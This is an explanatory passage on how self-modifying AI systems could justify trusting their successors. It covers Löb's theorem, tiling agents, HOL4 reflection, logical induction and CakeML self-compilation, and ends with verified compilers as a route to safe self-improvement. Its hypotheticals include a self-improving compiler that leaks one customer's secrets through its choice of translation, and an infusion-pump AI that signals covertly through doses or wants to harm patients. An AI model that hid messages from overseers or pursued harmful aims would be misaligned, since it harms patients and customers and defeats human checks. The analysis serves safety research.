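One workaround is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be a system T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves safe is safe". An AI that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the added axiom is about T₀'s proofs, not T₁'s own. Adding the same kind of axiom about T₁ gives a system T₂, which an AI can use to approve a successor that uses T₁, and so on.

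This approach allows only a limited number of successors, because each generation must use a lower-numbered system than the last. An AI that starts with T₁₀₀ and replaces itself every night will reach T₀ after 100 nights, and the version that uses T₀ can't approve another successor of this kind. Someone could start with a system that justifies trust in all the numbered ones at once, but the first successor would have to use one of the numbered systems, and later successors would move down from there to T₀. Later generations can also prove less than earlier ones, even though they are meant to be improvements.

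Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the countdown, but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. One way is to have every generation use the same system, which contains an unspecified number κ. An AI that reasons about κ further steps can accept its successor's conclusions about κ − 1 steps.

Another approach builds on a proof that some agents can approve similar successors if they can first prove certain facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that cause-and-effect diagrams with a particular structure meet these conditions. An AI in a hospital would still need good evidence that the ward fitted such a diagram.

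### Reflection in HOL4

The idea of counting steps also works in a real proof assistant. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) considers an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. The system could require a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement, and check that the new version leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. People would then need to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the logic's conclusions are true. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because people, rather than the system, justify trusting the logic.

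If a new version may also change the checker, the system needs a way to establish trust in proofs each time. Fallenstein and Kumar built a copy of HOL4's logic inside HOL4. By assuming that a very large infinite set exists (one whose size is a "strongly inaccessible cardinal"), they could prove statements of the form "if the inner copy proves S, then S". But a proof in the inner copy could not use the same assumption, so the method worked only once.

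To repeat it, they count both the sets and the updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it leads to, behave safely through t updates. Let Big(t) mean that there are t of these very large sets, each inside the next. The system installs v only if it receives a proof of

for every t, Big(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem is that whenever such a proof exists,

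for every t, Big(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

This is enough to verify the first version, v₀. For t = 0, engineers need to check only what v₀ does before any update. For t + 1 updates, they also need to know that any version v that v₀ installs is safe for the remaining t. Since v₀ installs v only if it has the required proof, Big(t + 1) guarantees this. So v₀ meets the same condition that it requires of its successor, and the successor can require it of the next version. Trusting a proof requires one extra set, but each update also reduces the number of remaining updates by one.

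Somebody still has to accept that Big(t) holds for every t. HOL4's logic can't prove this, but it follows from a stronger axiom that set theorists commonly study.

The two had automated the logical part in around 1,800 lines of code, but had not yet built a system that replaces itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the work ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory, and that the next goal was to build toy agents that reason this way.

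A simpler method does without stronger logics. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a theorem prover that lets users replace its whole proof checker if they prove that the old checker's rules could already prove everything the new one accepts. The proof only compares two sets of rules, without asserting that either is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. People who trust the first checker can then trust every later one. An AI using this method can never adopt a new axiom, but it can become much better at finding proofs. That restriction seems mild given that the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only Lean's three standard axioms.

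### Agents that weigh probabilities

MIRI thought it unlikely that real AI systems would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but it studied such agents because they seemed the best available model of reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms. The usual alternative is an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected benefit, but standard models treat such an agent as separate from its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it models and has to reason about its own parts.

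Probabilities offer a way around Löb's theorem because, as Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013, the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2016 Garrabrant and others published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. They showed that a reasoner using this method learns to trust its future self. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later consider a statement at least 90% likely, it considers the statement about 90% likely now. But this holds only in the long run, and their result doesn't establish how long an AI must wait before relying on it.

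*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems about when an agent would want to change itself. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a policy in advance that lists what it will do in every situation. Suppose one policy has the pump's AI rewrite itself so that it will later give a patient 3 units instead of 2, and another has it give the 3 units without a rewrite. If results depend only on how the AI behaves, the two policies are equally good, so the AI never has a reason to prefer the rewrite.

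They find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has made every decision in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. A more realistic agent decides each case as it comes, but it can get stuck in bad habits. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing if the choices differ. If it is 90% sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4.50 on average and pressing green only $1. It therefore presses red, although it would earn more by always pressing green, and it might want to rewrite itself to do so.

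Their first theorem about such agents assumes that these traps don't arise. They admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and they propose more detailed assumptions. Even with these, the agent must know all the logical consequences of what it believes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement for an agent that learns over time, and replaces one of the assumptions with a gap that shrinks to zero on average.

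A shrinking average failure rate may not be enough for safety. If something went badly wrong at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the failure rate would be 1% after 10,000 steps and 0.1% after a million. The rate would approach zero, but the failures would never stop, and with a pump each one could kill a patient.

An agent that sees no reason to change itself may still have bad aims. If the pump's AI wanted to harm patients, a theorem of this kind would give it no reason to stop wanting that. Demski and colleagues suggest that knowing when people can justifiably trust an AI is perhaps even more important than knowing whether an AI can trust its successor.

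### A compiler that compiles itself

Some programs already help to produce their own successors, with proofs, and never meet the Löbian obstacle. A compiler is itself a program, and a verified one comes with a theorem like this:

for every program p and every input x, the compiled version of p gives the same output on x as p does.

Since the theorem covers every program, it covers the compiler's own source code. The compiled compiler must therefore translate every program as the source code would, so it is correct too. If it is used to compile the source code again, the result is also correct, and by induction this holds for any number of rounds.

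The theorem is about what programs output, so the compiler never has to conclude that whatever its successor proves is true. The proof assistant's kernel, which is outside the loop, checks the theorem, and the definition of a correct translation stays the same throughout.

The best-known compiler of this kind is for CakeML, a relative of the ML language that Milner designed for proof assistants. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, explains how the developers compiled it with itself inside HOL4. They combined three theorems:

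1. The compilation method, written as a mathematical function, translates every program correctly.
2. A particular CakeML program carries out that method.
3. Applying the method to that program gives a particular list of low-level instructions.

Together these show that the instructions carry out the compilation method. Nobody has to trust an existing compiler to produce them, so a back door hidden in a compiler, as Thompson described, could enter at fewer points. HOL4 still runs on ordinary compiled code, and Kumar accepts that "a line must be drawn somewhere". According to the project's website, CakeML now has a verified compiler for six kinds of processor, and the developers have compiled it with itself in the same way.

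The developers performed one round of self-compilation inside the proof assistant. Yong Kiam (2017) asked in *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, a message to their mailing list, whether they could prove a theorem about k rounds, with all but the first taking place outside the proof assistant. He thought they probably could with their existing tools, but expected the theorem to contain some "weird nested assumptions" about each run.

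Repeating the process with the same source code soon stops helping, because if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, the second round produces the same instructions as the first. To improve further, the compiler needs new source code, with a new proof that it translates correctly, or some freedom to choose among correct translations.

### Using compilers to study self-improvement

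A 2026 proposal, *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, recommends giving the compiler that freedom. It challenges researchers to build a verified compiler that compiles itself and uses many processors at once to search for better translations. A faster compiler could search further in the same time, and so might find an even faster version of itself. The result would also be useful, because better compilers reduce the hardware that AI needs.

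However, a program has many correct translations, and a compiler that is free to choose among them could leak secrets through its choice. Suppose a company runs the compiler as a service for many customers. The compiler could choose its translation of one customer's program based on another customer's secret source code. The first customer would receive a correct program that also carried stolen information, much as the pump's AI could send a message through its choice of doses. Even a compiler with no choice of output could leak secrets through how long it takes to answer.

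The proposal's remedy is for people to define a menu of fixed behaviours that they know are safe and let the system choose one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once". Researchers have used a similar approach to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. The remedy depends on people thinking of every kind of leak when they write the menu, so compilers are a good place to measure how often they miss one. A program that leaks information also does much less harm than an unsafe AI.

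### Is retraining a network like compiling a program?

Some changes to an AI resemble compilation. An AI could speed up the software that runs its own network, and people could demand a proof that the rewritten software performs the same calculation. Retraining is different because it is meant to change what the network does.

| Change | What should stay the same | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
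| Faster software for the same network | Every output, apart from tiny rounding differences | A proof about the software, as for a compiler |
| Storing the learned numbers less precisely | Outputs, to within a set tolerance | A network verifier, if the network is small enough |
| Retraining on new data | Safe behaviour, while many other outputs change | A network verifier for narrow rules; for safety in general, no exact statement exists |

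The compiler's induction also depends on each version matching the last exactly. If A behaves exactly like B, and B exactly like C, then A behaves exactly like C, and the same holds over a thousand versions. If each version only approximately matches the last, the differences can add up. Suppose the hospital could prove that each retraining changes the dose proposed for any patient by at most 0.1 units. After 100 retrainings, the proposed dose could still have moved by 10 units.

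The hospital could avoid this drift by checking every version against a fixed rule, such as the limit of 4 units when the heart rate is below 50, instead of comparing it with its predecessor. A network verifier might be able to do this for a small network. For a large language model that designs its successor by retraining, people would need a fixed rule that captures safe behaviour and a verifier that could handle the network, and they have neither. The proposal for self-improving compilers acknowledges that current systems may never fit a good definition of alignment, and suggests also considering AI systems designed from the start to be easier to specify and prove things about.
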